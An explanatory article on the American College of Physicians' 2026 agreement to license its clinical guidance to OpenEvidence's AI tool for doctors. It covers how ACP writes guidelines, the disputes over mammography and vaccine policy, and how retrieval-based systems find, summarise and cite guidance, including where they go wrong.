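# The agreement between the American College of Physicians and OpenEvidence to put clinical guidance into an AI tool for doctors

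## What did the American College of Physicians and OpenEvidence agree?

In November 2026 the American College of Physicians (ACP) announced that it would license its content to OpenEvidence, a US company, for use in the company's AI tool for doctors. ACP is the American professional body for internal medicine, the medical care of adults, and it publishes recommendations on that care. A doctor types a medical question into OpenEvidence's tool and gets a written answer with citations to the medical literature.

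A licensing agreement between ACP and OpenEvidence "will integrate ACP content into OpenEvidence's clinical decision support platform", according to the subtitle of ACP's announcement. The announcement, headlined "ACP and OpenEvidence collaborate to enhance physician access to trusted clinical guidance", has a dateline of 5 November, but ACP posted it on 9 November.

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations for decisions about patients. Examples include a warning that appears when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact, a risk calculator, and an electronic textbook. OpenEvidence is a newer type built around a large language model, an AI system that has learned from text and produces text in reply to a question. The software first looks for relevant documents, a step engineers call retrieval, so that the model can base its answer on them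 and cite them.

Doctors use such a tool at the point of care, which is when and where a clinician makes decisions about a particular patient. "Clinician" includes nurse practitioners and physician assistants as well as doctors. The distinction between clinicians and physicians matters to ACP, which announced an ethics paper in February 2026 under the heading "Physicians Are Not Providers". In its November headline, ACP mentions access only for physicians, although OpenEvidence also admits nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

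### What a content licence settles

A content licence is a contract that lets one party use another's published material on agreed terms. Copyright protects the wording, tables and figures of a medical recommendation, but not the fact that an organisation made it. Any AI tool may therefore report that ACP recommends a mammogram every two years for women aged 50 to 74 at average risk of breast cancer. With a licence, the tool may also copy and display ACP's text.

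Those conditions matter to the doctor who reads the answer. The software can find the paragraph about patients with kidney disease only if the licence covers full documents, not just abstracts. A licence may allow the company to train its model on the text, or only to look the text up and cite it. It may also require the company to replace old versions by a deadline. The commercial terms cover how long the contract runs, whether the publisher may sell the same material to a competitor, who pays whom, and whether the publisher can see what doctors ask.

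According to ACP's headline and subtitle, the agreement is a licence under which ACP provides material to OpenEvidence. They describe that material only as "content", which is a broad term, and don't cover the other points.

OpenEvidence's contracts with other medical societies don't show what ACP agreed to. The American College of Cardiology (2025), for instance, announced a year earlier that it and the company would convene a group of heart specialists to study what clinicians were asking. A society that only licenses its documents and one that builds new products with the company could both describe the arrangement as a collaboration.

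### The American College of Physicians

ACP describes itself as the largest medical specialty organisation in the US. Most of its members are internists, doctors who specialise in internal medicine. It also admits residents, medical students, doctors abroad and some affiliates who are not physicians. More than 31,000 members hold the honorary rank of fellow. In March 2026 ACP named the physician LeRoi Hicks as its chief executive.

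Much of ACP's work is political. In the week of the OpenEvidence announcement, it was protesting against cuts to doctors' payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, and for most of 2026 it had been fighting the government over vaccine schedules. But its standing with clinicians rests at least as much on what it publishes. The term "ACP content" could refer to quite different things.

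One is *Annals of Internal Medicine*. ACP's report from its 2026 annual meeting, *Annals of Internal Medicine presents breaking scientific news*, calls it the college's flagship journal. Its editor-in-chief, Christine Laine, is also a senior vice president of ACP. *Annals* prints original research by outside scientists alongside ACP's own statements, so a licence for the journal would cover far more than ACP's advice. ACP's *Clinical Information* page lists further products. The *Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program* (MKSAP) is a course that internists use to keep their knowledge up to date. JournalWise is an alert service for important new articles from more than 120 medical journals.

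The headline's phrase "trusted clinical guidance" suggests that ACP is mainly providing its clinical guidelines, though a headline is weak evidence of what a contract covers. A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations for care, written by an expert committee. A trial report gives the effect of one treatment in one group of patients. The committee weighs many such reports and recommends that doctors offer the treatment, avoid it, or discuss it with the patient.

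ACP issued several pieces of such advice in 2026. In February it recommended an mRNA vaccine against COVID-19 for adults at increased risk, and in March a protein vaccine against RSV, a respiratory virus, for everyone aged 75 or older. The mammography statement followed in April. In June ACP issued a "living" guideline on drugs for overweight and obesity, which it plans to revise as evidence arrives. On 5 October, a month before the OpenEvidence agreement, it recommended hormonal therapy as a first-line treatment for the hot flushes and night sweats of menopause.

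Suppose a doctor wants to know what to try first for a 52-year-old patient whose hot flushes keep her awake. A language model whose training ended in the summer was not trained on ACP's October recommendation. Without looking anything up, it will give whatever the older literature favoured, probably just as confidently. A tool that retrieves documents first can do better, but only if the new recommendation is among the documents it searches and the search finds it. A licence can help make the recommendation available to search, but does not by itself help the search find it.

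Another electronic reference tool, DynaMed, carried ACP's work before OpenEvidence did. Its publisher, EBSCO, sells databases to libraries and hospitals. DynaMed's editors write and update summaries of medical topics. According to EBSCO's *Clinical Experts Working with the American College of Physicians (ACP)*, DynaMed includes thousands of ACP tables, images and graphics. Specialists recruited by ACP review many of DynaMed's internal medicine topics, and several ACP members sit on DynaMed's executive board.

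ACP members get an extended version, DynaMedex, as part of their membership. In *Latest updates on ACP's priorities, initiatives* (2025), ACP told members that by the spring of 2025 DynaMedex had its own AI feature, Dyna AI, which users could switch off. In late November 2026, after the OpenEvidence announcement, ACP's website still listed DynaMedex among its clinical resources, next to ACP's own search page with the text "Treating a patient? Researching a topic? Get answers now."

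Internists could already get ACP's material electronically before the agreement, including through a product with AI in it. The agreement adds OpenEvidence, which is free to clinicians whether or not they belong to ACP, whereas DynaMedex is a benefit for dues-paying ACP members.

### OpenEvidence

Daniel Nadler founded OpenEvidence and runs it. *Latest OpenEvidence News & Updates*, from the company-tracking site Distill Intelligence, dates the founding to 2021, but the site is an aggregator, so the date may be unreliable. The tool came out in 2023, according to *OpenEvidence*, a review by the librarians Philip and Kurian (2026). They place the company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, but its recent press releases come from Miami. OpenEvidence says it launched through a programme for young companies at Mayo Clinic Platform, part of the Mayo Clinic, a well-known American hospital group.

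The tool is free for health professionals, but they have to register. The company checks clinicians against their National Provider Identifier, a number the US government issues to health care providers. The company earns revenue from advertising. In early 2025 the tool drew on about 35 million publications, according to the investment researchers Contrary Research, and each answer cited its sources so that doctors could check it.

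Most of the growth has come since then. In 2025 the company's chief medical officer gave a talk for the Council of Medical Specialty Societies (CMSS), an umbrella body for groups such as ACP. CMSS's *OpenEvidence*, which summarizes the talk, puts use at more than 400,000 US physicians and 17 million questions a month. PYMNTS's *OpenEvidence Brings Hands-Free Medical AI to 860,000 Clinicians* gives the number of clinicians using it by the spring of 2026 as 860,000.

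The first figure counts physicians and the second counts all clinicians, so together they don't show that use doubled in about a year. *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026), by the family doctor behind Common Sense Family Doctor, summarises a study in the medical journal *JAMA* that allows a better comparison. The study counted 556,200 physicians among more than 950,000 US clinicians who had put questions to the tool between January 2024 and June 2026. The number of physicians using it therefore grew, but more slowly than doubling in a year. The study's count also covers everyone who asked a question in those two and a half years, so some will have tried the tool only once. The company calls itself the most widely used medical AI platform among US physicians.

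OpenEvidence's *Announcements* record a $210 million funding round in July 2025 at a valuation of $3.5 billion. By May 2026 the company had raised another $250 million at a valuation of $12 billion, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cedars-Sinai gives clinicians enterprise access to OpenEvidence*. Before ACP joined, OpenEvidence had already signed agreements with the publishers of the two best-known American medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* group in February 2025 and the JAMA Network that June.

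During 2026 OpenEvidence also began to build its tool, which doctors had used on a phone or in a browser, into electronic health records (EHRs). These are the systems in which hospitals and practices keep patients' records, and American clinicians spend much of the working day using them. Inside the EHR, the tool can take account of the patient's drugs, allergies, other illnesses and earlier procedures, instead of using only what the doctor types. OpenEvidence announced its first agreement of this sort with a whole health system, Mount Sinai in New York, on 31 March. Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles followed in May.

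Hughes (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* that on 3 December, four weeks after the date on the ACP release, OpenEvidence offered the same connection free to every US hospital and health system. According to company details in Pennic (2026), *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*, the offer covers any certified EHR, with no licence or integration fee, and OpenEvidence has more than 500 health systems and provider groups as partners. The company also reports that at Cedars-Sinai, over 60% of questions drew on the patient's record six months after the launch.

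A patient's record is an attractive place for a body that writes guidelines, because recommendations depend on details such as age, risk and other illnesses, which the record contains. Pennic describes interactive flowcharts from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of cancer centres that writes guidelines, on the same screen as a patient's data. Pennic's examples don't include ACP's guidance, but so soon after the signing, that omission means little either way.

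In September 2026, OpenEvidence and the AI company Anthropic set out to bring the tool to physicians in low- and middle-income countries in Africa and Asia (Landi, 2026, *OpenEvidence partners with Anthropic, Penn Medicine to expand physician access to AI*). ACP recommendations assume American patients and, often, the tests and drugs that an American clinic can order. A contract of this kind would have to settle, among other things, whether ACP's licence covers users abroad.

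### The problem of unanswered questions

OpenEvidence explains its purpose by saying on its website that the amount of medical research published each year doubles every five years, and that no doctor can keep up. That is a fair description of the literature, but a less exact one of what goes wrong in a consulting room, where a doctor needs an answer to one question about one patient. Two older studies, which Common Sense Family Doctor summarises, looked at that situation directly.

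Around the turn of the century, John Ely and colleagues observed 103 family doctors for two half-days each and recorded 1,101 questions that came up as the doctors saw patients, or roughly five per doctor per half-day. The doctors looked for answers to 399 of them (36%) at the time, and each search took less than two minutes on average. They nearly always asked a colleague or used a printed source, and consulted a computer only ten times.

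The study shows that doctors' searches in the middle of a clinic were brief. Some of the 702 questions were probably idle, and some doctors may have looked up the answer that evening, so the counts don't show that any patient came to harm.

By 2022 the technology had changed. A study of 31 family doctors and other generalists, published that year in the journal *PLOS ONE*, found that online resources could answer 93% of clinical questions. But for 32% of the questions it took more than five minutes to get to the answer, which the author of Common Sense Family Doctor considers too slow for the point of care. That leaves about six questions in ten with an answer inside five minutes. Even five minutes is long beside the searches that Ely's team observed, which took less than two on average. (The blog's author favours AI tools as a faster way to find answers, and discloses that OpenEvidence has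 a partnership with the American Academy of Family Physicians, which publishes the journal *American Family Physician*.)

One study measured what doctors did and the other what the resources could deliver, and 31 doctors is a small group. Together, the studies still suggest that the main obstacle to finding answers had changed. In Ely's day, the answer was often on a shelf in another room or not in the building at all. Two decades later, it was nearly always online, but doctors had trouble getting to it before the patient had to leave.

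Both studies predate OpenEvidence, the second by a year, so neither can show whether a language model closes the gap. A tool that replies in seconds clearly addresses the delay, but a careful doctor may then have to spend the minutes saved checking the citations.

Another finding from 2022 was that the answers to most of the questions were found in summaries of evidence that someone had already appraised. Clinical guidelines are summaries of this kind. Before the agreement, OpenEvidence was already fast and had millions of research articles. ACP can add judgements about what those articles show as a whole, and their value depends on how ACP reaches them.

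## How does the American College of Physicians produce its guidance, and why do guidelines disagree?

ACP's guideline programme, started in 1981, is one of the oldest in the US. Its standing Clinical Guidelines Committee decides what to recommend, with support from ACP staff and evidence reviews from outside researchers. The committee had 14 members in 2019, according to ACP's *American College of Physicians releases paper on methods*. Twelve were physicians in general internal medicine or specialties such as kidney disease and geriatrics. The other two were members of the public, with the same voting and authorship rights as the physicians.

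### From a question to the evidence

Anyone can suggest a topic through ACP's website. The committee then decides which patients, treatments and outcomes the guideline will cover. For example, the June 2026 guideline on obesity drugs covers "nonpregnant adults with overweight or obesity in outpatient settings", so a doctor won't find an answer there for a 15-year-old or a hospitalized patient.

The next step is a systematic review, in which researchers search for every study on the question using a method they set in advance, so they can't pick the studies they like. ACP gets its reviews from university and research groups. A team at Cochrane Netherlands, part of an international network that specialises in such reviews, reviewed studies of obesity drugs, and a team in Minnesota reviewed studies on menopause. Members of these teams can join the committee's discussions but can't vote.

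Trials usually compare a drug with a placebo, but doctors want to know which of two drugs is better. For obesity, the Dutch team therefore used a network meta-analysis, which compares drugs indirectly through a comparator they share, such as placebo. To take invented numbers, suppose drug A takes off 12% of body weight more than placebo and drug B takes off 8% more, each with a margin of error of 3 points. The estimated difference between A and B is 4 points, but the errors combine (the square root of 3² + 3²) to a margin of about 4.2. Both drugs clearly work, but B could still be as good as A. Rankings of drugs tend to be less certain than the finding that each one works.

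A second Dutch team reviewed whether the obesity drugs were worth their cost. For depression and migraine, ACP also obtained reviews of what patients value, such as avoiding a particular side effect.

### Rating the evidence and the recommendation

ACP rates the evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a method that guideline bodies in many countries use. ACP adopted it in full in its current methods paper, which ACP's *The Development of Clinical Guidelines and Guidance Statements* (2019) summarises. GRADE is meant to limit the effect of panel members' opinions and prejudices, according to *Development of the Italian clinical practice guideline on diagnosing and treating obesity*.

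A panel using GRADE makes two ratings. The first is how certain the panel is that the true effect is close to the estimate, on a scale of high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from studies that only observe patients starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies were badly run, if their results conflict, if their patients differ from those the guideline is for, if the studies were too small, or if unfavourable results seem to have gone unpublished. They rate each outcome separately, so the evidence on a drug may be high certainty for weight loss and low certainty for preventing deaths.

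The second rating is for the strength of the recommendation. *Pan American League of Associations for Rheumatology treatment recommendations* defines a strong recommendation as one made with high confidence that the benefits outweigh the risks for most patients, and a conditional one as made with less confidence, often because the evidence is poor. A doctor can follow a strong recommendation with nearly every patient it covers, but needs to discuss a conditional one with each patient, because well-informed patients will make different choices.

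Good evidence doesn't always lead to a strong recommendation. A panel may be certain that a drug has a small benefit and still doubt that most patients would think it worth the side effects. Some bodies do tie the strength of a recommendation to the quality of the evidence. *Management and prevention of anemia (acute bleeding excluded)*, from a French panel, reserved strong recommendations for high-level evidence. Two panels could therefore agree about every trial, both report using GRADE, and still give their recommendations different strengths.

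The obesity guideline shows how much the committee still has to decide after the evidence is rated. For adults with a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or more, ACP made semaglutide and tirzepatide its joint first-choice drugs, alongside changes in diet and exercise. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, explains why they rank equally. Tirzepatide produced more weight loss and a better quality of life, while semaglutide probably reduces deaths and major events such as heart attacks, which researchers have yet to establish for tirzepatide. No trial can determine how to weigh extra weight loss against a lower risk of death, and the committee left that judgment to the doctor and patient.

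Below those two, ACP ranked phentermine-topiramate second, liraglutide third and naltrexone-bupropion fourth. For people with a BMI of 27 to 30 and a related illness such as diabetes or high blood pressure, it listed only semaglutide or tirzepatide, then liraglutide. ACP advises doctors and patients to discuss factors including cost, availability, other illnesses, life expectancy and the patient's goals before starting or switching drugs.

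The recommendation is conditional. By convention, guideline writers use "recommends" for a strong recommendation and "suggests" for a conditional one. In the guideline, as reproduced by Guideline Central (2026), "ACP suggests initiating one of the following". But in its press release, ACP (2026) "recommends semaglutide and tirzepatide as first-line options". A doctor who reads only the release, or a software summary of it, will think the advice is firmer than it is.

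The October guideline on menopause rests on 90 randomised trials of drugs for hot flushes and night sweats. Oestrogen made these symptoms less frequent and milder, according to Live Well News' *Hormone therapy is first choice for hot flashes* (2026). Women who have a uterus take a progestogen with it. Some antidepressants and the newer non-hormonal pills made the symptoms less frequent but not milder. ACP ranked oestrogen first, the antidepressants venlafaxine and desvenlafaxine second, and five other drugs third. But few trials compared one treatment with another, and most were too short to detect long-term harm.

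Ten days later the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists issued its own menopause guidance, its first update since 2014. It too recommends hormone therapy, alongside certain antidepressants and other drugs, but it emphasizes the breadth of options and fitting treatment to the patient. Catherine Cansino, who helped write it, called the safety of hormone therapy "well-established" in NPR's *Hot flashes, night sweats, insomnia* (2026). Short trials can't establish that, so the obstetricians' confidence presumably comes from other evidence, such as long follow-up studies. ACP also asked a narrower question, about drugs for hot flushes and night sweats, while the obstetricians covered insomnia and mood swings as well.

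### Who gets to vote

Everyone who works on an ACP guideline must disclose their financial and intellectual interests in health care from the previous three years, according to MDedge's *ACP unveils clinical guideline disclosure strategy*. ACP then rates each conflict of interest as high, moderate or low (Medical Xpress, 2019). Members with a high conflict may not take part in discussion, voting or authorship. Those with a moderate conflict may join the discussion but may not vote or be an author, and those with a low conflict face no restrictions.

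"Intellectual" interests mattered most in ACP's *Conflicts of Interest Management* (2026), a record of rulings for a January meeting. Of the 12 committee members listed, five had a moderate conflict on at least one topic, always because of their own research rather than drug company money. Carolyn Crandall had published several recent papers on menopause, so she could discuss that guideline but not vote on it. The same restriction applied to Paul Shekelle on obesity, and to Jeffrey Tice and Douglas Owens on breast cancer screening.

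A drawback of the rule is that it takes the vote away from the members who know a subject best. ACP evidently thinks that people who have built a career on a treatment or test are poorly placed to judge it, and that they can share what they know in the discussion. Specialist societies, by contrast, often leave the guideline to the specialists.

Outside reviewers read the draft before ACP publishes it in *Annals*, usually with the evidence review, a one-page visual version and a summary for patients. Because *Annals* is ACP's own journal, the outside review matters more than it would elsewhere. ACP also completes a checklist for each guideline from the Guidelines International Network, an association of guideline bodies. In the checklist for obesity, *Guidelines International Network Standards for Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2026), ACP answered "yes" to every item, from a balanced panel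 to a plan for updates. Because ACP fills in the checklist itself, the checklist is useful mainly for finding where each step is documented.

### Guidelines, living guidelines and shorter advice

ACP publishes four kinds of recommendation, according to ACP's *Clinical Guidelines & Recommendations*, and they don't all involve the same amount of work.

The clinical guideline is ACP's fullest form of guidance, with its own systematic review and GRADE ratings. ACP considers most clinical guidelines lapsed after five years unless it updates them first. The menopause guideline is a standard guideline of this type.

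ACP keeps checking its three living guidelines against new evidence. They cover depression, osteoporosis and, since June, obesity. The depression guideline, first published in 2023, had received four update alerts by March 2026, and the osteoporosis guideline received its second in September. Both are still labelled "Version 1", so the new evidence has apparently not been enough for ACP to rewrite the recommendations. These updates are awkward for software that searches medical literature, because several documents have nearly the same title and only the newest is current.

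ACP writes a guidance statement when other organisations have issued conflicting guidelines. As ACP explained with its 2019 statement on mammography, the committee assesses those guidelines and the evidence behind them, but does not search the literature again. This makes a guidance statement quicker to produce, but the committee can miss a trial that none of the other organisations considered.

Best practice advice gives practical direction without the graded recommendations of a full guideline. ACP used this format in 2025 for cannabis in chronic pain. Practice points are short, fast answers that ACP began writing during the COVID-19 pandemic. The practice points on treating COVID-19 outside hospital reached their third version in February 2026.

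### Mammograms before the age of 50

ACP's April 2026 mammography advice is a guidance statement, which means ACP wrote it because guidelines disagreed. It applies to women at average risk of breast cancer who have no symptoms. It excludes anyone who has had breast cancer or a high-risk breast lesion, who has a high-risk mutation such as BRCA1 or BRCA2 or another inherited breast cancer syndrome, or who had high-dose chest radiation when young.

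*Screening for Breast Cancer in Asymptomatic, Average-Risk Adult Females* (2026) recommends routine mammograms every two years from age 50. Women aged 40 to 49 should first discuss their risk, their preferences and the uncertainty over benefits and harms with their doctor, and then be screened every two years if they want it. From 75, or earlier if life expectancy is limited, doctor and patient should discuss stopping.

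The statement also covers dense breasts, in which tumours are harder to see on a mammogram. It says doctors should consider adding tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, but should not add ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging.

Two other American bodies recommend starting mammograms earlier. The US Preventive Services Task Force is a panel of outside experts that advises on screening and other preventive care, and its ratings help determine what insurers must pay for in full. The American College of Radiology represents the doctors who read mammograms.

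| | Ages 40 to 49 | Ages 50 to 74 |
|---|---|---|
| ACP (2026) | Discuss; every two years if the woman wants it | Every two years |
| Task Force (2024) | Every two years | Every two years |
| American College of Radiology | Every year | Every year |

By her fiftieth birthday, a woman will have had ten mammograms if she follows the radiologists' advice, or five if she follows the Task Force's. If she follows ACP's, she may have had five or none.

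ACP drew on the same systematic reviews as the Task Force, along with Canadian and European ones, according to NEJM Clinician. New trials therefore don't explain why their advice differs. Until 2024 the Task Force itself had left breast cancer screening for women in their forties to individual choice. It changed its advice because breast cancer was becoming more common in women under 50, and because new computer models estimated a better balance of benefit and harm.

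Their first disagreement is over how far to trust those models. If more women in their forties get cancer, screening will find more cancers, and a model can estimate how many deaths that prevents. But the estimate depends on assumptions about how fast tumours grow and how much it helps to treat them earlier. ACP still calls the benefit at this age uncertain.

They also give different weight to the harms. ACP (2026) lists false positives and the distress they cause, extra tests, radiation, overdiagnosis and overtreatment, and says these may together outweigh the benefit for women in their forties. A false positive is a suspicious result that turns out not to be cancer. Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused trouble, so the patient is treated needlessly. Over ten years of yearly mammograms, 50% to 60% of women have at least one false positive, according to a summary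 of the statement in HCN's *Screening for Breast Cancer in Asymptomatic, Average-Risk Adult Females*. Overdiagnosis rises with age and is worst after 70, so false positives are probably the larger part of ACP's case for women in their forties.

But that figure is for yearly screening, which neither ACP nor the Task Force advises. If every mammogram carried the same independent chance of a false alarm, a 50% to 60% chance over ten mammograms would mean roughly 7% to 9% for each one. About 29% to 37% of women would then have at least one false alarm over five mammograms. This is only a rough guide, because real risks vary from one mammogram to the next. Still, the figure is a better argument against the radiologists' schedule than against the Task Force's.

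Finally, guidelines differ on what to do when the benefits and harms of screening are closely balanced. The Task Force made screening the default, with a grade B rating that, NEJM Clinician notes, widened insurance coverage. ACP bases the decision on the woman's own preference. Women who understand the same evidence may disagree about whether to accept several false alarms for a small chance of catching a cancer early. A good conversation about this takes time that a busy clinic may not have, while a default also reaches women whose doctors never raise the subject.

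The radiologists object most strongly. HealthDay (2026) reported that their college and the Society of Breast Imaging said ACP's advice relies on "outdated and hyperbolic information" and may contribute to thousands of additional deaths. The number of additional deaths depends on how many women would skip screening because of the advice and how many deaths yearly mammograms prevent in this age group. The two sides disagree about the second number. Radiologists see the cancers that screening catches and those it caught too late, and they also earn money from mammograms. ACP's committee has no such income at stake, but its conflict rules barred the two members who had recently done research on breast screening from voting.

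ACP has moved a little towards its critics. In 2019 it wrote that potential harms outweigh benefits "in most women aged 40 to 49 years", as *Screening for Breast Cancer in Average-Risk Women* records, and that screening should stop at 75. It now calls the balance of benefits and harms in that age group uncertain, and advises discussing whether to stop at 75. NEJM Clinician nonetheless sums up the new statement as reaffirming a start at 50. That is fair shorthand, but a doctor who relied on it might turn away a 44-year-old who wants a mammogram and who should get one under ACP's advice. An AI tool that condenses the statement into one sentence could mislead doctors in the same way.

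### The 2026 disputes over federal guidance

ACP's quarrel with the Task Force over mammography was an ordinary professional disagreement. During 2026 ACP came to the panel's defence.

In May the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed the Task Force's two vice chairs. The Supreme Court had ruled in June 2025 that the secretary may remove Task Force members at will. On 21 May the American College of Physicians said it was "alarmed by abrupt firing" of members.

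Kennedy named eight new members of the US Preventive Services Task Force on 17 September (Gleeson, 2026, *Kennedy appoints 8 new US Preventive Services Task Force members*). They included specialists instead of experts in prevention and general medicine, which worried many doctors (Stein, 2026, *Doctors raise concerns about views and experience of members*). The American Medical Association (AMA) called the new line-up a significant departure and wanted primary care to keep a strong voice. ACP said the appointees must work from evidence and free from political interference, but did not reject them outright.

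Specialists have knowledge that a panel of generalists lacks. But screening is for healthy people, most of whom will never get the disease, and a doctor who treats only the sick sees few of the people harmed by false alarms. ACP also has a practical stake, because its guidance statements reuse the evidence reviews of bodies like the Task Force. The full title of *New Task Force Members Raise Questions* (2026), from the researchers' association AcademyHealth, suggests that the association was more worried about that supply of evidence than about the new members.

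The vaccine dispute started earlier. Kennedy had already remade the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines and put vaccination sceptics on it (Kovac, 2026, *RFK, Jr. is turning his attention to another vital health advisory group*). The administration argued for a shorter childhood schedule because the US recommended more vaccines for all children than comparable rich countries did. In December 2025 President Trump told health officials to compare the American schedule with those countries' and change it to match theirs where theirs was better.

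ACP replied on 5 January that basing vaccine schedules on those of other countries would put American lives at risk. Comparing countries' schedules is a reasonable place to start, but it doesn't settle much, because whether a vaccine is worth giving to every child depends on how common the disease is locally and how reliably the health system catches cases. A country where everyone has a family doctor can leave out a vaccine at less risk than one where many people have no insurance.

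In March a federal judge blocked the changes to the schedule and suspended appointments to the vaccine committee. The White House turned to executive orders. ACP objected on 1 June to an order directing changes to the schedule, and on 10 August called such an order "problematic, deeply concerning" and a barrier to access. A week later more than 210 medical and patient groups opposed an order on childhood vaccines.

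Most of ACP's members treat adults, so its vaccine recommendations overlap only partly with that dispute. In February, ACP advised adults at increased risk to get vaccinated against COVID-19, whereas the CDC had dropped its general recommendation in October 2025 and left the choice to each patient and clinician. The two were closer on RSV. Both bodies' advice covered everyone aged 75 or older, but the CDC's, issued in 2024, stated no preference for the protein vaccine that ACP chose.

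In these cases ACP's advice is firmer than the federal advice. ACP's advice on mammograms for women in their forties is more cautious than the federal advice. That difference predates the dismissals, since the Task Force set its starting age of 40 in 2024, under its former members.

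## How does a guideline become an answer in OpenEvidence?

Suppose a doctor asks OpenEvidence whether a 44-year-old woman at average risk of breast cancer needs a mammogram. ACP, the Task Force and the American College of Radiology take three different positions, and a good answer has to find all three and report each one correctly. (The example is an illustration, and none of the answers discussed here are recorded outputs of the tool.)

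OpenEvidence has publicly outlined its system. Philip and Kurian describe it as retrieval-augmented generation, which means writing an answer from retrieved documents. Jack Lindeman, who works on the company's commercial strategy, said in Healthcare Brew's *OpenEvidence offers ‘ChatGPT for doctors’ and learns only from verified medical journals* (2025) that a search finds the guidelines, papers and reviews that address the question, and the company adds "a layer of conversational fluency" on top.

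Nadler gave more detail in *The AI Product Going Viral With Doctors*, a 2025 interview with Sequoia Capital, one of OpenEvidence's investors. He said that about half a dozen models pass tasks to one another, and that most are small and built for a single job, such as finding or ranking documents. In January 2026 OpenEvidence described a "conductor" model that sends each question to the model for the most relevant medical specialty. Nadler withheld the rest as trade secrets. Published research on similar systems explains how each step works and how it can fail, though OpenEvidence's software may differ in the details.

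Systems of this kind typically work in six steps, and some combine the writing and the citing.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | The doctor's question | Search queries |
| Retrieval | The queries | Passages that may be relevant |
| Ranking | Those passages | A short list, best first |
| Writing | The question and the short list | An answer in prose |
| Citation | The answer and the short list | Links from sentences to sources |
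| Display | The answer and its links | The page the doctor reads |

### Finding the right documents

Doctors word their questions differently from guideline titles, so the software has to translate them into search terms. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (2025), a paper about choosing the right scan for a patient, gives an example in which "best imaging for breast pain" becomes a search for "breast pain" or its medical term, "mastalgia", together with imaging, mammography, MRI or CT. A program called DeepRetrieval, which learned to write such queries, found 65% of the relevant publications, compared with 25% for another system. It still missed about a third, though the test is only loosely comparable to answering a doctor's question, which usually needs only a few key documents.

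For the mammogram question, the translation must keep "average risk". Without it, the search may return advice for women with BRCA mutations, whom ACP's statement excludes. Philip and Kurian warn that the accuracy of OpenEvidence's answers depends on how clearly the user words the question. A doctor who types "mammogram at 44?" hasn't stated the patient's risk, so the software has to infer it. If the conductor sent the question to a cancer model instead of one for general medicine, guidelines from cancer organisations might come up first.

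The queries then go to an index of documents, which the software has usually cut into passages. A keyword search looks for the words in the query. A semantic search turns the query and every passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. It can match "44-year-old" with "women in their forties", which a keyword search would miss.

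*Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes SCEPTER, a system that uses both keywords and meaning to find papers. It searches PubMed, the US government's index of medical papers, by keyword and within a range of years. It then reorders the results by meaning, drops those below a relevance threshold, and has a language model screen the remaining abstracts. SCEPTER gets too few papers if the query is too narrow, and irrelevant papers that make the answer worse if it is too broad.

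SCEPTER limits evidence to a range of years to exclude older evidence that may conflict with current guidelines. But a date doesn't reliably show whether guidance is current. A range starting in 2025 would exclude the Task Force's 2024 recommendation, which is still in effect, and one starting in 2019 would include the mammography statement that ACP has since replaced.

That old statement could mislead a doctor who asks this question. Its title uses "Average-Risk Women", while the 2026 title uses "Average-Risk Adult Females", so a keyword search for "woman at average risk" will probably favour the older document. A semantic search will treat the two titles as nearly the same, which gives it no basis for ranking the newer one higher. A doctor who got the older one would read firmer advice against screening than ACP now gives. The software therefore needs a record that the 2026 statement replaces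 the old one, and ACP is the obvious body to supply it.

The writing model reads only the few passages that rank highest. OpenEvidence has not published its ranking formula, but the labels in the reference list under its answers offer a clue. OpenEvidence's *New Feature* describes labels for sources that are highly relevant, come from a top journal or are new research, and the company's list of announcements dates them to August 2023. If the ranking uses the same criteria, they could conflict. For example, a system that gave too much weight to newness would rank a single mammogram study from last month above the three older guidelines, whose panels had weighed many studies.

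### Writing and citing

A language model that shortens a recommendation can easily drop a qualification. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) lists what an answer must preserve: whether the source is for or against something, whom it covers, under what conditions, the quantities, the outcomes, the degree of certainty, and whose finding or advice it is.

An answer can misstate ACP's advice for women in their forties in almost any of these ways. "ACP recommends mammograms every two years from age 40" leaves out the condition that the woman wants them. "ACP recommends against mammograms before 50" replaces the woman's choice with advice against screening. "Experts recommend mammograms from age 40" hides the disagreement among experts by not identifying which ones. All three sentences read smoothly, and a doctor in a hurry would have little reason to doubt them.

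The model may also add something from its training that none of the passages contain. Nadler told Sequoia that OpenEvidence deals with this by training its models on peer-reviewed literature and official medical sources, with no connection to the public internet. That should keep out the health blogs he complains about. But the peer-reviewed literature contains plenty of outdated medicine, including ACP's 2019 statement, and a model can draw a wrong conclusion from two accurate papers.

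Citations let the doctor catch these mistakes if they support the sentences they follow. A citation may lead to a real document that is irrelevant to the claim, contradicts it, or isn't sufficient to support it, so *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that review patient records, breaks each report into single claims. Suppose the answer on mammograms advised yearly screening and cited ACP. The link would work and the document would be on the right subject, but ACP advises screening every two years.

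Software can do some of this checking. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026), a language model compares each medical claim with the retrieved passages and labels it supported, refuted, without evidence, or ambiguous, which means that some passages support the claim and others contradict it. "Women should start mammograms at 40" should be labelled ambiguous because guidelines disagree, but "The Task Force recommends starting at 40" should be labelled supported because it only reports one organisation's recommendation, which the doctor can check in one click.

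A sentence may lack support because of a problem several steps earlier. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) examined AI answers about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. Two reviewers divided 96 answers between them and judged the citations separately from whether the answer was correct, since a correct answer can have a bad citation. For unsupported answers, they recorded whether the system had missed a relevant document, had found it but ignored or misread it, or could not have found the information because it wasn't in the record. The doctor sees an unsupported sentence in every case, but fixing a missed document requires better search, fixing a misread one requires a better writing model, and filling in missing information requires more documents.

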